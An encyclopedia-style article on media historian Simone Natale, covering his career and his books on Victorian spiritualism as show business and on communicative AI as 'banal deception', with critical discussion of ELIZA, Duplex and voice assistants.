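# Simone Natale: media historian of spiritualism, deception and artificial intelligence

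## Education, academic posts and editorial work

Simone Natale is an Italian media historian at the University of Turin who studies what people believe about the technologies they communicate with. His best-known books are *Supernatural Entertainments* (2016), on Victorian spiritualism as show business, and *Deceitful Media* (2021), on artificial intelligence as a medium that depends on deceiving its users.

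Media history is the study of how communication technologies, their uses and ideas about them have changed over time. Spiritualism is a movement, which historians usually date from 1848, whose followers believed that the dead communicate with the living through people called mediums. Communicative AI means AI systems built to exchange messages with people, such as chatbots and voice assistants. The Turing Test is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people conversing with it take it for a human.

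### Career

Natale is from Turin and received his PhD in Communication Studies from the city's university in 2011. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation at the University of Cologne. It started on 1 January 2012, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Prof. Dr. Simone Natale*, and his host was Irmela Schneider at the Institute for Theatre, Film and Television Studies. His articles from 2012 and 2013 are about nineteenth-century photography, early cinema and spirit mediums as celebrities.

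He went from Cologne to New York for the fall of 2013 as a fellow of the Italian Academy for Advanced Studies at Columbia University. The academy received about 220 applications for 21 fellowships that year, its director wrote in the *Annual Report 2013–2014* (2014). Natale's project was on Eusapia Palladino, an Italian medium who toured New York and Boston in 1909. Columbia suited the subject because Palladino had held "experimental" séances in the university's physics laboratory and one of its philosophers, Dickinson Miller, had exposed her tricks. That semester Natale also published his first article in German and began the final revisions of the book that grew out of his dissertation.

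His next post was a lectureship in the Institute for Cultural Studies at Humboldt University Berlin. In 2015 he moved to Loughborough University in England, where he directed the undergraduate programmes in Communication and Media from 2018 to 2020, according to the university's *Professor Simone Natale*. He became a senior lecturer there, according to International Policy Digest's contributor's note, *Simone Natale*. His biographies regularly mention Concordia University in Montreal but don't give a year. He was probably there before the fall of 2013, since the Italian Academy's *Fellows 2013–2014* already mentions his teaching and research in Canada.

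| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | PhD in Communication Studies | University of Turin |
| from January 2012 | Humboldt postdoctoral fellow | University of Cologne |
| probably before fall 2013 | Teaching and research | Concordia University, Montreal |
| fall 2013 | Fellow of the Italian Academy | Columbia University, New York |
| about 2014 | Lecturer, Institute for Cultural Studies | Humboldt University Berlin |
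| 2015 to 2020 or 2021 | Lecturer, later senior lecturer; programme director 2018–2020 | Loughborough University |
| 2019 | Visiting research fellow | University of Bremen |
| since 2020 or 2021 | Associate professor | University of Turin |
| fall 2022 | Humboldt fellow | University of Bremen |

The sources disagree about whether Natale returned to Turin in 2020 or 2021, but 2020 is more likely. According to Loughborough University, he left in 2021 to take up the associate professorship at Turin. The University of Turin's *Simone Natale*, the author's note to Routledge's *Museums and the History of Computing* and the website of The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics for general readers, all give 2020. These three are probably not independent, since they probably all draw on notes that Natale supplied. But he ought to know when he started, and his term as programme director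 at Loughborough also ended in 2020. He remains a visiting fellow at Loughborough.

Loughborough also calls him "Professor", probably as a courtesy rather than because of a promotion, since Italian associate professors use the title too. The University of Turin still listed him as an associate professor in April 2026, as did the Humboldt Foundation in May, although the foundation also puts "Prof. Dr." before his name. There is no sign of a promotion since then. At Turin he teaches the history and theory of media and the history of cinema, and gives workshops on digital disconnection and on AI for communication.

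### Media, Culture & Society

Natale has been on the editorial team of the journal *Media, Culture & Society* since 2019. He started as assistant editor, and a profile of him from around the fall of 2022 by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin still listed him under that title. By 2024 he was one of the journal's editors.

Much of his work there has been on Crosscurrents, the part of the journal for short commentaries and debate. A themed section in Crosscurrents is looser than a special issue. The editors announce a topic and invite short essays on it. For the two most recent sections, they published each essay as they accepted it, so each section ran across several issues. Natale had earlier co-edited Crosscurrents sections on online anonymity (2019) and the limits of digital disconnection (2020). Separately from Crosscurrents, he and Andrea Guzman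 introduced a themed section on AI in the journal in 2022.

The section on Western media theory grew out of an essay the journal published in 2019, in which a scholar named Nikoi described being an international graduate student in a North American communication department where colonialism was an underdeveloped question in the theory. The editors then asked other scholars to describe their own encounters with the field's canonical texts, which tend to treat the English-speaking West as the norm, and ten essays followed. Natale co-wrote the closing editorial, *encounters with Western media theory* (Keightley, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reviews the essays and describes a disagreement among them without resolving it. All the contributors object that Western work is treated as general while work from elsewhere has to be labelled with its country. Some, including Cheruiyot and Ferrer-Conill,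 conclude that scholars outside the West should deliberately drop the regional label so that readers judge the theory and the method. Jin would keep the context, and wants media studies to work more closely with area studies and cite more research in languages other than English.

They admit that publishing the essays one at a time, which let contributors answer each other, left readers with little sense of the whole. The editorial was partly meant to fix that.

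For its next open call, the journal invited pieces on how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected the field's basic vocabulary. Each author took one keyword, such as "welfare" or "telepresence", and the journal published eight pieces in three issues over two years. In the closing editorial, *Rethinking keywords in media and cultural studies during and beyond COVID-19*, Natale, Li and colleagues (2024) criticize pandemic research for copying the public language of emergency and looking mostly at short-term responses, and they call for a longer view. The clearest example is Jérôme Bourdon's essay on telepresence, which describes how people separated by a crisis used the post as a substitute for meeting long before video calls existed. Natale takes a similar historical approach to AI.

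### Funded research

The largest grant that Loughborough University lists for Natale is £201,158 from the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder. The grant funded Circuits of Practice, a project on how museums tell the history of computing. Natale led it, working with Ross Parry of the University of Leicester and Petrina Foti, then at Loughborough. Loughborough dates the project 2020–2022, but Natale has written that it ran between 2019 and 2021.

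The partners were the telecommunications company BT and nine museums. Six of the museums are British: the Science Museum and the Victoria & Albert Museum in London, the National Science and Media Museum, the Centre for Computing History in Cambridge, and the Bletchley Park museum and The National Museum of Computing, both on the wartime codebreaking site at Bletchley Park. The others are the Computer History Museum in California, the Leonardo da Vinci science museum in Milan and Miraikan in Japan. Circuits of Practice says on its website that its name comes from the electronic circuit, where connections between different components make complex operations possible. The first substantial product was the *Circuits of Practice research report* (Natale, Parry and Foti, 2022). In 2024 Routledge published *Museums and the History of Computing*, which the same three edited.

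In *Introduction*, his opening chapter to that book, Natale (2024) starts from a gap in the research. Scholars who study the stories societies tell about digital technology have mostly relied on newspapers and popular books, and have paid little attention to exhibitions. Museum researchers have mostly treated digital technology as a tool for running a museum, and less often as something to collect. Natale thinks the gap matters because these stories feed public debate, which shapes how governments regulate the technology, and influence what curators judge worth keeping.

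Computing is awkward to exhibit because it includes both hardware and software, and technical standards keep changing. Martin Campbell-Kelly and Mark Priestley write about the choice between restoring an old machine, building a replica and emulating it in software on a newer computer. The Victoria & Albert Museum faced a harder problem when it acquired WeChat, the Chinese social media platform. An online service has no single object to display, so the curators had to work out new procedures for adding one to a collection.

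Natale focuses on a different difficulty. By the time curators plan an exhibition, the public already knows the tales of lone inventors such as Alan Turing and Steve Jobs, and technology companies have publicised their own versions. Rachel Boon and Tilly Blyth describe how the Science Museum responded by shifting its focus from famous machines and their heroes to what ordinary objects reveal about how people made and used the technology. Natale adds that the vocabulary also goes out of date. His example is the "metaverse", which Meta pushed to the centre of public debate and which soon lost credibility as the company's plans fell short.

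The book refers throughout to the "lives" of digital objects. The archaeologists Rosemary Joyce and Susan Gillespie had argued that this phrase projects the course of a human life onto things that have none. Natale replies that he wants to study exactly this projection, in which people give objects uses and meanings that change as the objects pass from a shop to a home to a museum store. He more or less accepts that objects have no lives of their own, but keeps the word to describe what people do with them.

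Natale acknowledges that most of the cases come from the northern hemisphere. Many of the contributors are museum staff writing about their own collections, so the book is strong evidence of how curators choose but weaker evidence of what visitors learn. Natale's larger hope is that exhibitions equip people to question technology, but this would need support from studies of visitors.

Two doctoral projects ran at the same time. The AHRC gave £74,500 for the first, which ran from 2019 to 2023 and studied the Electrophone between 1894 and 1938. The Electrophone was a British service that carried live performances to listeners over telephone lines. Natale was first supervisor, and the partners were BT, the Science Museum Group and the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano. The project's title, "Broadcasting before broadcasting", refers to the fact that the service offered something like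 radio entertainment decades before radio stations existed.

The other was an £80,000 Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) studentship for 2020–24, awarded to Iliana Depounti for an ethnography of commercial AI chatbots as companions and mental health aids. Natale was again first supervisor. Of all these grants, it has contributed most to his later work on AI, because Depounti went on to co-write work on artificial sociality with him and co-edit a special issue on the subject.

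### Return visits to Germany and advisory roles

Natale's connection with Germany continued after he left Berlin for Loughborough. In 2019 he had a visiting fellowship worth €4,500 at ZeMKI, the University of Bremen's centre for media and communication research. The Humboldt Foundation also lists Christian Katzenbach as his host at both HIIG in Berlin and ZeMKI. The ZeMKI stay he hosted was in the fall of 2022, on a Humboldt fellowship. The dates of the Berlin stay are less clear, but HIIG lists Natale as a former fellow of its research group on innovation, entrepreneurship and society. Natale and Katzenbach later published with Paolo Bory on the stories people tell about strong and weak AI.

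He has also advised on policy, though there is little public information about this work. The University of Turin says he has worked as an AI expert for two bodies, one of which is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that merged with the OECD's work on AI in mid-2024. The OECD lists him as a speaker at the partnership's summit in Belgrade, held on 3 and 4 December 2024 according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit 2024*. The OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work* does not list him among the participants, so if he belonged to one of the partnership's standing groups, it was a different one.

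The other body is the Global Task Force on AI in Education, which the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, set up in September 2024. It used what Brookings calls a "premortem", in which participants imagine that AI in schools has failed by 2035, ask why, and work out what people could do now to prevent it. The task force consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents and technologists in 50 countries and reviewed over 400 studies. Its final report, *A new direction for students in an AI world*, came out in January 2026 with 12 recommendations and the finding that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. Brookings does not mention Natale in its public summaries of the task force or the report, so the extent of his involvement is unclear and the report's conclusions can't be assumed to be his.

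## Spiritualism as show business, and the turn to AI

Histories of spiritualism usually begin in 1848 in a cottage in Hydesville, in upstate New York, where two adolescent sisters, Kate and Margaret Fox, began exchanging knocks with what they said was the spirit of a dead man. Natale, in *Supernatural Entertainments* (2016), thinks the sisters' first demonstration before a paying public matters more. It took place on 14 November 1849 at Corinthian Hall, a theatre in nearby Rochester, where nearly four hundred people paid twenty-five cents each to hear the "Hydesville rappings". The sisters became famous and performed on both sides of the Atlantic. Much later they confessed to trickery, then retracted the confession.

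### Mediums as performers

Natale's argument starts with the market for entertainment in the nineteenth century, when people in American and British cities gained more free time and more money to spend on leisure. Showmen offered them panoramas, dime museums, freak shows and stage magic, and advertised in the new cheap newspapers. Mediums entered this trade, hiring managers and agents, placing advertisements and going on tour. The most famous drew newspaper readers to spiritualism as actors drew people to the theatre.

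Mediums also profited from doubt, as showmen did. P. T. Barnum, the leading American showman of the period, understood that people would pay to see something partly because they suspected it was a fake, so he stirred up arguments about his own exhibits. Ercole Chiaia, who promoted the medium Eusapia Palladino, publicly challenged the psychiatrist Cesare Lombroso to test her. Lombroso refused at first, but when he sat with her in 1891, she became much more famous.

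Media historians such as Jeffrey Sconce and John Durham Peters had already linked spiritualism to the telegraph. They pointed out that the two arrived in the United States at about the same time, and that spiritualists used the telegraph to picture how messages might cross from the other world. Natale accepts this, but he thinks spiritualism differed from centuries of earlier belief in ghosts and haunted houses mainly in how far it brought those beliefs into the market for entertainment.

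The evening at Corinthian Hall was much like a freak show. It opened with a short lecture, and then the audience watched a "living curiosity". Spiritualists called their religion scientific, but this did little to separate them from Barnum, because popular science was a show too. The Royal Polytechnic in London, which existed to teach the public about science, used optical illusions to make ghosts appear. The clearest difference between mediums and stage magicians was that mediums claimed to have supernatural powers.

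Most séances, though, took place in private houses among small circles of believers. Natale raises this as an objection to his own argument and replies that the private séance was also a parlour game. The sitters gathered around the table where the family received visitors and played cards, and the evening borrowed from amateur conjuring and home theatricals. These séances weren't always very private, either. Catherine Berry, a well-known British medium, wrote in 1876 that so many people had attended her sittings that she had in effect held them in public. In *How Spiritualism Spread*, a review for the magazine Public Books, James P. Stanley (2016) finds the discussion of home séances the more interesting part of the book, and picks out Natale's suggestion that the séance held a place in the home that radio and television would later fill. This part is also more speculative, because the use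 of the same table for cards and séances is good evidence that séances could be fun, but weaker evidence that people attended for that reason.

Spirit photographs are portraits in which a faint second figure, supposedly someone dead, appears with the sitter. They served as religious keepsakes and curiosities, and Natale connects them with the ghosts of early cinema. In *Spreading the Spirit Word*, an article on spiritualist publishing, Natale (2015) shows that believers mostly didn't take the photographs alone as proof. From the 1870s at the latest, it was common knowledge in the movement that any photographer could fake a ghost, so believers accepted a picture only when a trustworthy person vouched for it. In 1882 a British spiritualist magazine printed the testimony of Julius Plaetz, a professional photographer in Kansas City, that Lizzie Carter had taken spirit photographs in his gallery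 and that he had found no sign of fraud. William Mumler, who made such pictures for a living, filled much of his memoir with statements from people who recognised the dead in them.

The testimony persuaded people at least as much as the image did, and it was also entertaining to read. The medium George Redman said that a spirit made him walk into a shop and buy a box, which turned out to hold a revolver, shortly before two robbers attacked him in the street. The psychologist George Beard rightly complained in 1879 that stories from non-experts could never establish a scientific fact, but people still bought them.

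### Belief and amusement

Calling a séance entertainment can sound like calling it insincere. Many sitters wanted to speak to a dead child or husband, and a historian who groups séances with freak shows may seem to mock the sitters.

Natale answers that treating spiritualism as entertainment is insulting only if faith and amusement exclude each other, which he thinks historians have assumed without much argument. He quotes the historian Daniel Herman, who complained that scholars treat spiritualism with an "almost grim seriousness". In Natale's account, a séance was a religious ritual, an investigation of the spirit world and a good evening out. The people who ran séances meant them to be both uplifting and entertaining.

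His best evidence comes from believers. "Seed Corn", an 1872 leaflet sponsored by the London spiritualist publisher James Burns, set out a marketing plan supposedly dictated by the spirits. Spiritualists were to hand out millions of short tracts, priced at sixpence a hundred, on the estimate that every hundred would bring in at least one subscriber to a spiritualist paper. They were also to hold free meetings and welcome "erratic, striking, and comical manifestations", because these drew the thoughtless crowd, to whom wiser members could then give the tracts.

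This is fairly convincing for the organisers and publishers, but less so for the sitters. Natale relies heavily on spiritualist books and periodicals, which were trying to attract readers, so they probably over-represent lively séances. Someone who went once, in grief, and told nobody would hardly appear in them.

Reviewers mostly accepted the argument. The publisher quotes only favorable critics, such as Susan Zieger, who called the book ambitious and overdue, and Pericles Lewis, who welcomed it as a corrective to work that ignores the entertainment value of spiritualism. In a much longer review, Stanley says he thinks Natale's main achievement is to document thoroughly that mediums were indistinguishable from other performers. Another book in the same review discusses Mina Crandon, a Boston doctor's wife who performed as "Margery" in the 1920s, outside Natale's period. She had no background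 in show business and took no money from her sitters, so she doesn't fit what he says about professionals, but the newspapers made her a star, which fits what he says about celebrity.

Natale's argument is harder to apply to France, where Allan Kardec founded a school of spiritualism, usually called spiritism, that spread through southern Europe and Latin America and is still strong in Brazil. Kardec regarded séances as moral instruction and disapproved of amusement at them. Natale limits his book to Britain and the United States, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that mixing religion and fun was partly an Anglo-American habit. The contrast isn't complete, however. Natale had noted in his article on publishing that Kardec reported asking the spirits how to run his journal, and that they advised him to combine the serious with the entertaining and appeal to curiosity. The journal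 had about 1,800 subscribers by early 1866.

Natale shows that spiritualists sold their religion, but he says little about how this affected the religion itself, which is the larger gap in the book. Commerce may have emptied the faith of meaning, or it may have kept it alive when science was challenging older beliefs. A comparison with Catholic shrines such as Lourdes, which were becoming commercial in the same years, might have helped.

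Natale and the photography historian Nicoletta Leonardi edited *Photography and Other Media in the Nineteenth Century* (2018), which treats photography as part of the history of communication, alongside the telegraph, the post and the popular press, rather than the history of art. Natale had already treated spirit photographs this way, as pictures that circulated with printed stories.

In the other book, *Believing in Bits*, Natale and the religion scholar Diana Pasulka (2019) collected essays on digital media and the supernatural. According to the summary circulated by ECREA, the European association for communication research, the book argues that religious beliefs and practices have become inseparable from how digital media work. A more modest claim is easier to defend, namely that people who can't see how an algorithm reaches its results often describe it in the language of magic. The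 title of Natale's own chapter, "Amazon can read your mind", refers to the feeling that a shop knows what a customer is thinking when it recommends products.

### Stories about media

By then Natale had a general theory of such talk, which came partly from his work on mediums. In the article on spiritualist publishing, he had noticed that mediums' life stories followed a pattern. The gift appeared in early childhood, for instance, and each colourful episode supported the claim that mediumship was real. For this he drew on Ernst Kris and Otto Kurz's classic study of anecdotes about artists, which he used again a year later to think about technologies.

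Natale (2016), in *Unveiling the Biographies of Media*, defines the biographies of a medium (here a means of communication, such as radio) as the body of stories people tell about how it was born, grew up, and perhaps died. Other scholars had written "biographies" of objects to follow their changing uses, but Natale uses the word for the stories themselves. He uses the plural because a medium always has more than one. For example, two stories explain why a compact disc holds seventy-four minutes of music. In one, the president of Sony wanted room for Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, and in the other, Philips wanted a disc about the size of a cassette. The historian Jonathan Sterne, from whom Natale takes the example, points out that the first story makes the CD an object of high culture and the second makes it a product of industrial habit.

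The anecdotes also recur from one technology to the next. Early film audiences supposedly fled from the image of an approaching train, and radio listeners supposedly panicked in 1938 when Orson Welles broadcast *The War of the Worlds* as if it were news. Historians have shown that both stories are false or greatly exaggerated. Natale points out that they also share much the same plot, in which inexperienced people mistake a new medium for reality, and that similar tales had already been told about stage magic and photography. He thinks people repeat them because a familiar plot makes an unfamiliar machine easier to live with.

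Political parties can also use such stories. The Five Star Movement, which became Italy's second-largest party at the 2013 election, told voters that television and newspapers were dying and that the established parties would die with them.

Natale's most debatable claim is that the accuracy of an anecdote should be a secondary question. He borrows a principle from the sociologist David Bloor, who held that the same kinds of causes should explain true and false beliefs. There is also a practical reason to put accuracy second, since debunking a story means retelling it, which may help it survive. But someone still has to find out whether the story is true. The train story is interesting largely because it is false. If audiences really had fled, there would be much less to explain about why people say they did. Natale can set the question aside only because film historians, whom he cites at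 length, have already answered it.

Natale (2016), in *There are no old media*, applied the same approach to the word "old". He considers three definitions of an old medium and finds that each fails. The first is based on objects, but a device discarded in one country may be in daily use in another. The second is based on use, but vinyl records fell out of use and then came back, prized for their sound. The third is based on when the technology appeared, but everyone calls television old and the computer new, although engineers developed both in the first half of the twentieth century. He concludes that "old" describes a relation between people and a medium, and that the useful question is who calls a medium old and what they gain by it. He credits the idea to Carolyn Marvin's *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), which he thinks later scholars cited more than they followed.

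The title overstates the case, as Natale more or less admits when he calls it provocative, since printing is older than television. But he does show that the everyday use of "old media" doesn't track age very well. Lesage and Natale (2019) later connected this to biography, arguing that people call media old or new because they understand time through life stories, including their own.

### ELIZA and the thinking machine

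Natale tests the theory most fully on ELIZA, a computer program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1964 and 1966. Many people consider it the first chatbot. Natale's *If software is narrative* (2018, in print 2019) explains how it worked. The program searched each sentence a user typed for a keyword. If it found one, it broke the sentence into segments by a fixed rule, swapped the pronouns, and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. When a woman typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA replied "your boyfriend made you come here". If no keyword matched, the program printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

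The rules were in a separate script, which a programmer could replace. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. This was a clever choice because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while adding almost nothing to it.

Weizenbaum wanted to show that a computer's intelligence was an illusion. In 1961 he had described an earlier program, which played a board game, and proposed measuring its author's success as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they took to catch on. But he wrote in 1966 that the magic would crumble once someone explained the workings in plain language. He compared ELIZA to an actress with nothing of her own to say, and its users to a fortune-teller's customers, who supply most of the meaning themselves. Natale, a historian of séances, saw the resemblance and later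 built his theory of banal deception on it.

Natale therefore treats ELIZA as a story about AI as much as a piece of software. The story had two competing versions, and he thinks Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, lost control of it.

| | ELIZA as illusion | ELIZA as thinking machine |
|---|---|---|
| What it was supposed to prove | People take a simple trick for intelligence | Computers can understand language as people do |
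| How it spread | Anecdotes about users whom the program took in | Press reports and comparisons with HAL, the computer in the film *2001* (1968) |
| What followed from it | Be wary of machines that seem to understand | Build more capable ones and give them real work |

In the best-known anecdote from the first version, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private, even though she knew how it worked. People usually tell this as a story of deception, but the sociologist Sherry Turkle thinks the secretary may have kept the illusion going because she wanted to. This is close to Natale's later claim that users can believe and disbelieve at once. The popular version leaves this possibility out, and Natale thinks anecdotes work by omitting whatever complicates the point.

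Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychologist who had collaborated with Weizenbaum, championed the second version. He built a similar program and hoped that a computer system could one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum found this dehumanising and asked whether anyone should live on the basis of "patent fraud, charlatanism, and unreality". He also revised ELIZA so that it would reveal its misunderstandings to users, but this made little difference to the program's reputation.

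Natale believes these stories shaped later views of AI in two ways. They gave programmers a goal, and a survey by Mark Marino found that people who make and use chatbots still measured them against ELIZA decades later. They also gave the public two ready-made positions, admiring the achievement or objecting to the deception. Commentators took both in 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that booked a hair appointment by telephone in a convincingly human voice.

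The evidence is better for the programmers than for the public. Natale shows that the stories circulated widely and that later arguments resemble them, but ELIZA can't have been the source of the second one, because by his own account people were already comparing humans with machines in the seventeenth century. The program probably became a memorable example in an old disagreement.

Later research has also complicated his description of the program. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, not as a chatbot. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Shrager, found the original code in MIT's archives in 2021. They count at least five major versions of ELIZA, with scripts for mathematics tutoring and psychiatric research as well as DOCTOR, and report that later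 versions were used to teach students at MIT and Harvard. They argue that the image of ELIZA as a simple therapist program is itself a legend, perpetuated by sixty years of copies.

This counts partly against Natale, who explained that the scripts were separate and that ELIZA could play other parts, but also called its workings rather simple and passed over the teaching versions. But it would be hard to find better support for his main idea, since the anecdotes about ELIZA were so good that even specialists lost sight of most of what it did.

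Natale then moved from a single program to AI in general, working with Andrea Ballatore, a researcher now at King's College London. *Imagining the thinking machine* (Natale and Ballatore, 2020) analyses articles about AI published in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the early 1970s. It identifies three habits in how people wrote about a machine that would reproduce the human mind. Writers borrowed ideas from other fields to describe what the programs did, treated present failures as problems that the near future would solve, and argued constantly about whether such a machine was possible.

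In this work, "myth" has the sense Natale had earlier adopted from the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who describes myths as living or dead rather than true or false. That matters for the second habit, because AI has overcome many of the shortcomings those writers dismissed. Studying how people talked about the future doesn't show which forecasts were sound, and two magazines for scientifically minded readers are a narrow sample of public opinion.

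The third habit, which goes back to Barnum, is the most original finding. Natale and Ballatore count the controversies as part of the myth, so a sceptic who insists machines will never think also helps keep the thinking machine in the news. Ballatore and Natale (2023) returned to this in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, where they describe AI's history since the 1950s as a series of failures and revivals.

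## Banal deception: the argument and its critics

When Google demonstrated Duplex in May 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of the assistant calling a hair salon. The synthetic voice paused and hesitated, and the woman at the salon took the caller for a person. The media scholar Zeynep Tufekci called this "straight up, deliberate deception". Others suspected that Google had faked the recording, because there was no background noise, the salon never gave its name and nobody asked for a contact number.

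Natale (2021) opens *Deceitful Media* with this dispute because he thinks both sides were wrong to focus on whether Duplex could pass as human. They argued as if there would be nothing to discuss if it couldn't. But nobody mistakes Siri for a person, and Apple still gave it a name and a human-sounding voice because people respond to them. Natale thinks this kind of deception is as central to AI as circuits, software and data.

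Natale uses the term banal deception for everyday deceptive effects that are part of how a medium works and help it fit into ordinary life. He places it at the opposite end of a spectrum from deliberate deception, such as a lie or a fraud, which is an outright attempt to mislead. Duplex is close to the deliberate end, since the salon employee was mistaken about who was calling, and Natale later wrote that it went beyond banal deception. Alexa is a typical banal case because its owners know what they bought.

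### The argument

Natale's first premise is that human perception is by nature open to deception. He takes an example from the philosopher Mark Wrathall, in which someone walking in the woods mistakes a bush for a deer. The same habit of finding patterns in shapes would on another day warn the walker of a dangerous animal, and a mind that never made the mistake would probably miss the animal too.

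Natale's next premise is that engineers designed modern media around these features of perception. A film projector shows still images fast enough for viewers to see movement. The MP3 format leaves out sounds that people can't hear, so a small file still seems complete. Natale concludes that the key event in media history since the nineteenth century was the rise of physiology, psychology and the social sciences, from which engineers learned what people notice and miss.

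This is a good account of film and sound recording, but it stretches the word "deception". The traditional definition, which Natale gives in a note, is causing someone to believe something false. People at the cinema see movement that isn't on the screen, but few of them believe anything false about it.

His last premise is that AI researchers did the same thing with social behaviour, starting with Alan Turing. In his 1950 paper, Turing asks whether machines can think, then drops the question because people can't agree on what thinking is. He replaces it with the Turing Test, a game of written messages between an interrogator and unseen players. Natale reads the test as a proposal about observers, in which a machine counts as intelligent when people talking to it take it to be so, though most people treat it as an exam for computers. *The AI of the Beholder*, a review in the journal *spheres*,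 reports that he thinks "Communication Game" would be a better name than Turing's "Imitation Game". Because the machine wins by fooling the interrogator, Natale concludes that Turing made deception part of the field from the start.

Natale came to this reading through his work on séances. He told the podcast Cyborg Goddess that sitters heard messages in sounds they would have ignored elsewhere, and that something similar can happen when people talk to machines. In his paper, Turing himself worried that telepathy could spoil the test, and suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

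Natale uses the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and the Loebner Prize as examples of programmers using what they knew about people. The prize was an annual contest, begun in 1991, in which judges chatted with programs and with people and tried to tell them apart. Programmers found that a program that couldn't answer a question did better if it rudely asked the judge why he was bothering it than if it said it didn't know. Some judges mistook humans for machines, and the writer Brian Christian won an award as the "most human human". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly called the contest "obnoxious and stupid". Natale agrees that it was a poor measure of progress in AI, but he values it as a record of what makes people attribute a mind to a program. He argues that Siri and Alexa later used some of the same tricks to make conversation feel sociable rather than to pass as human.

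Natale concludes from these premises that deception is part of how communicative AI works. The premises support a slightly weaker claim, that designers use people's social habits to make AI easier and more pleasant to use. An Alexa with a flat mechanical voice would sell badly, but it could still set a timer, which it couldn't do without circuits. Some of the engineering also moved away from imitating people. Speech recognition at IBM improved when researchers stopped copying how people understand speech and used statistics instead.

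Natale also makes a stronger claim, that AI has so far produced only "an illusion of intelligence". This claim has held up less well than the rest, because AI systems now solve problems that their users can't, and projection by the user wouldn't explain that. But the argument about banal deception doesn't depend on this claim, since a very capable system can still have a voice and manner that lead people to treat it as a friend.

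### Saying goodnight to Alexa

Natale gives banal deception five characteristics: it is ordinary, useful to the user, unnoticed, low in definition and designed into the technology. He cites research by Andrea Guzman showing that some people say goodnight to their voice assistants, a habit that illustrates all five characteristics.

Saying goodnight to Alexa is an ordinary thing to do, and probably takes about as much thought as patting a car on the dashboard. The people Guzman interviewed about Siri wondered whether it was making them lazy, and whether it was rude to talk to a phone in front of others. She had expected them to wonder about the boundary between humans and machines.

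The user also benefits, because the greeting is mildly enjoyable and treating the device as a member of the household makes it easier to fit into its routine. Natale therefore thinks she is responding to the device's features as its designers intended, not making a mistake.

The user doesn't notice the deception. She knows that Alexa doesn't sleep, and would say so if asked, but it doesn't occur to her that the friendly voice is designed to produce friendliness. Natale calls this "obliviousness", which is slightly misleading because she can be quite deliberate about the greeting itself.

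A medium has low definition when it leaves much for the user to imagine. Alexa has a name and a voice but no face or body, so each user imagines the rest, perhaps quite differently from other users. Natale thinks this makes the assistant feel personal and explains why voice assistants have spread further than humanoid robots, which leave less to the imagination. That may be part of the reason, but a robot that can move safely around a kitchen is also much harder to build than a speaker and costs far more.

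Finally, people at Amazon designed the effect. They chose the name and the voice, and they guessed that users would say "goodnight" and wrote a suitable answer. Natale prefers "deception" to "illusion" because a deception implies that somebody worked to bring it about. Focusing on the designers also lets him criticise how they pictured the user. He argues that computer scientists long imagined a white, educated man, and that companies gave their assistants female voices because of assumptions about how people react to gender.

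### Mindlessness, and believing both things

Psychologists already had an explanation for the goodnight. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people apply the rules of social life to computers. In one of their best-known experiments, people rated a computer more kindly when they gave the ratings on that computer than when they gave them on a different one. Nass and his colleagues later attributed such behaviour to "mindlessness", in which people rely on old categories and overlook what is new about a situation.

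Natale accepts the finding but rejects the explanation, because it assumes that people treat machines socially only when they aren't paying attention. People who wish Alexa goodnight, or ask Siri whether it is human, often know what they are doing and enjoy it. This is a fair objection to mindlessness as a complete theory, but it works less well against the experiments, where participants typically denied that they would be polite to a computer. Obliviousness covers both playful and inattentive users, which makes it harder to test because almost any reaction to a machine would fit it.

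Natale's own explanation is that people can believe and disbelieve at once. In his 2024 *Convergence* article, *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, he applies this to influencers, whose followers know that the accounts are carefully staged but still feel close to the person in them. He compares this with research on religion, which has found the line between belief and disbelief much less clear than people assume. On Cyborg Goddess he added the example of *The Exorcist*, which the studio promoted partly by pointing out that the Catholic Church really does perform exorcisms. Viewers could be frightened without deciding whether demons exist, and Natale thinks chatbot users often leave the matter open in the same way.

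### Objections

The most obvious problem is that the concept seems to cover ordinary perception. If seeing a film counts as being deceived, it is hard to think of an experience with media that doesn't. Natale raises this objection in the book and answers that mild and serious deceptions have the same roots, so studying the mild ones helps to explain the others. His best example, in the later *Convergence* article, is the deepfake, a video in which AI has replaced one person's face with another's. Deepfakes are not banal deception, but they work only because people ordinarily trust what they see on video.

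This is a good reason to study the two together, but it leaves unclear where banal deception stops. The requirement that somebody designed the effect helps a little, because it rules out Wrathall's bush, which nobody planted to look like a deer. But perspective in painting, the telephone and stereo sound would still count, and Natale seems content to include them all.

Natale does not require an intention to mislead for something to count as deception, though many philosophers would object that deception requires one. He argues that outsiders can rarely trace a feature of a commercial platform to a particular designer's decision, and that it is doubtful whether an algorithm can intend anything. If researchers had to prove intent first, they would have to ignore much that misleads people. He cites Jasmine McNealy, who compares social media platforms to huge phishing operations because their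 design keeps users from knowing how much data the companies collect.

This can be reconciled with the book, which prefers the word "deception" because somebody is responsible, if designers need only intend the effect. Someone who gives Alexa a warm voice wants people to like it, and needn't want them to believe anything false. But then "deception" implies an accusation that the argument doesn't support, and "illusion" might have been the better word.

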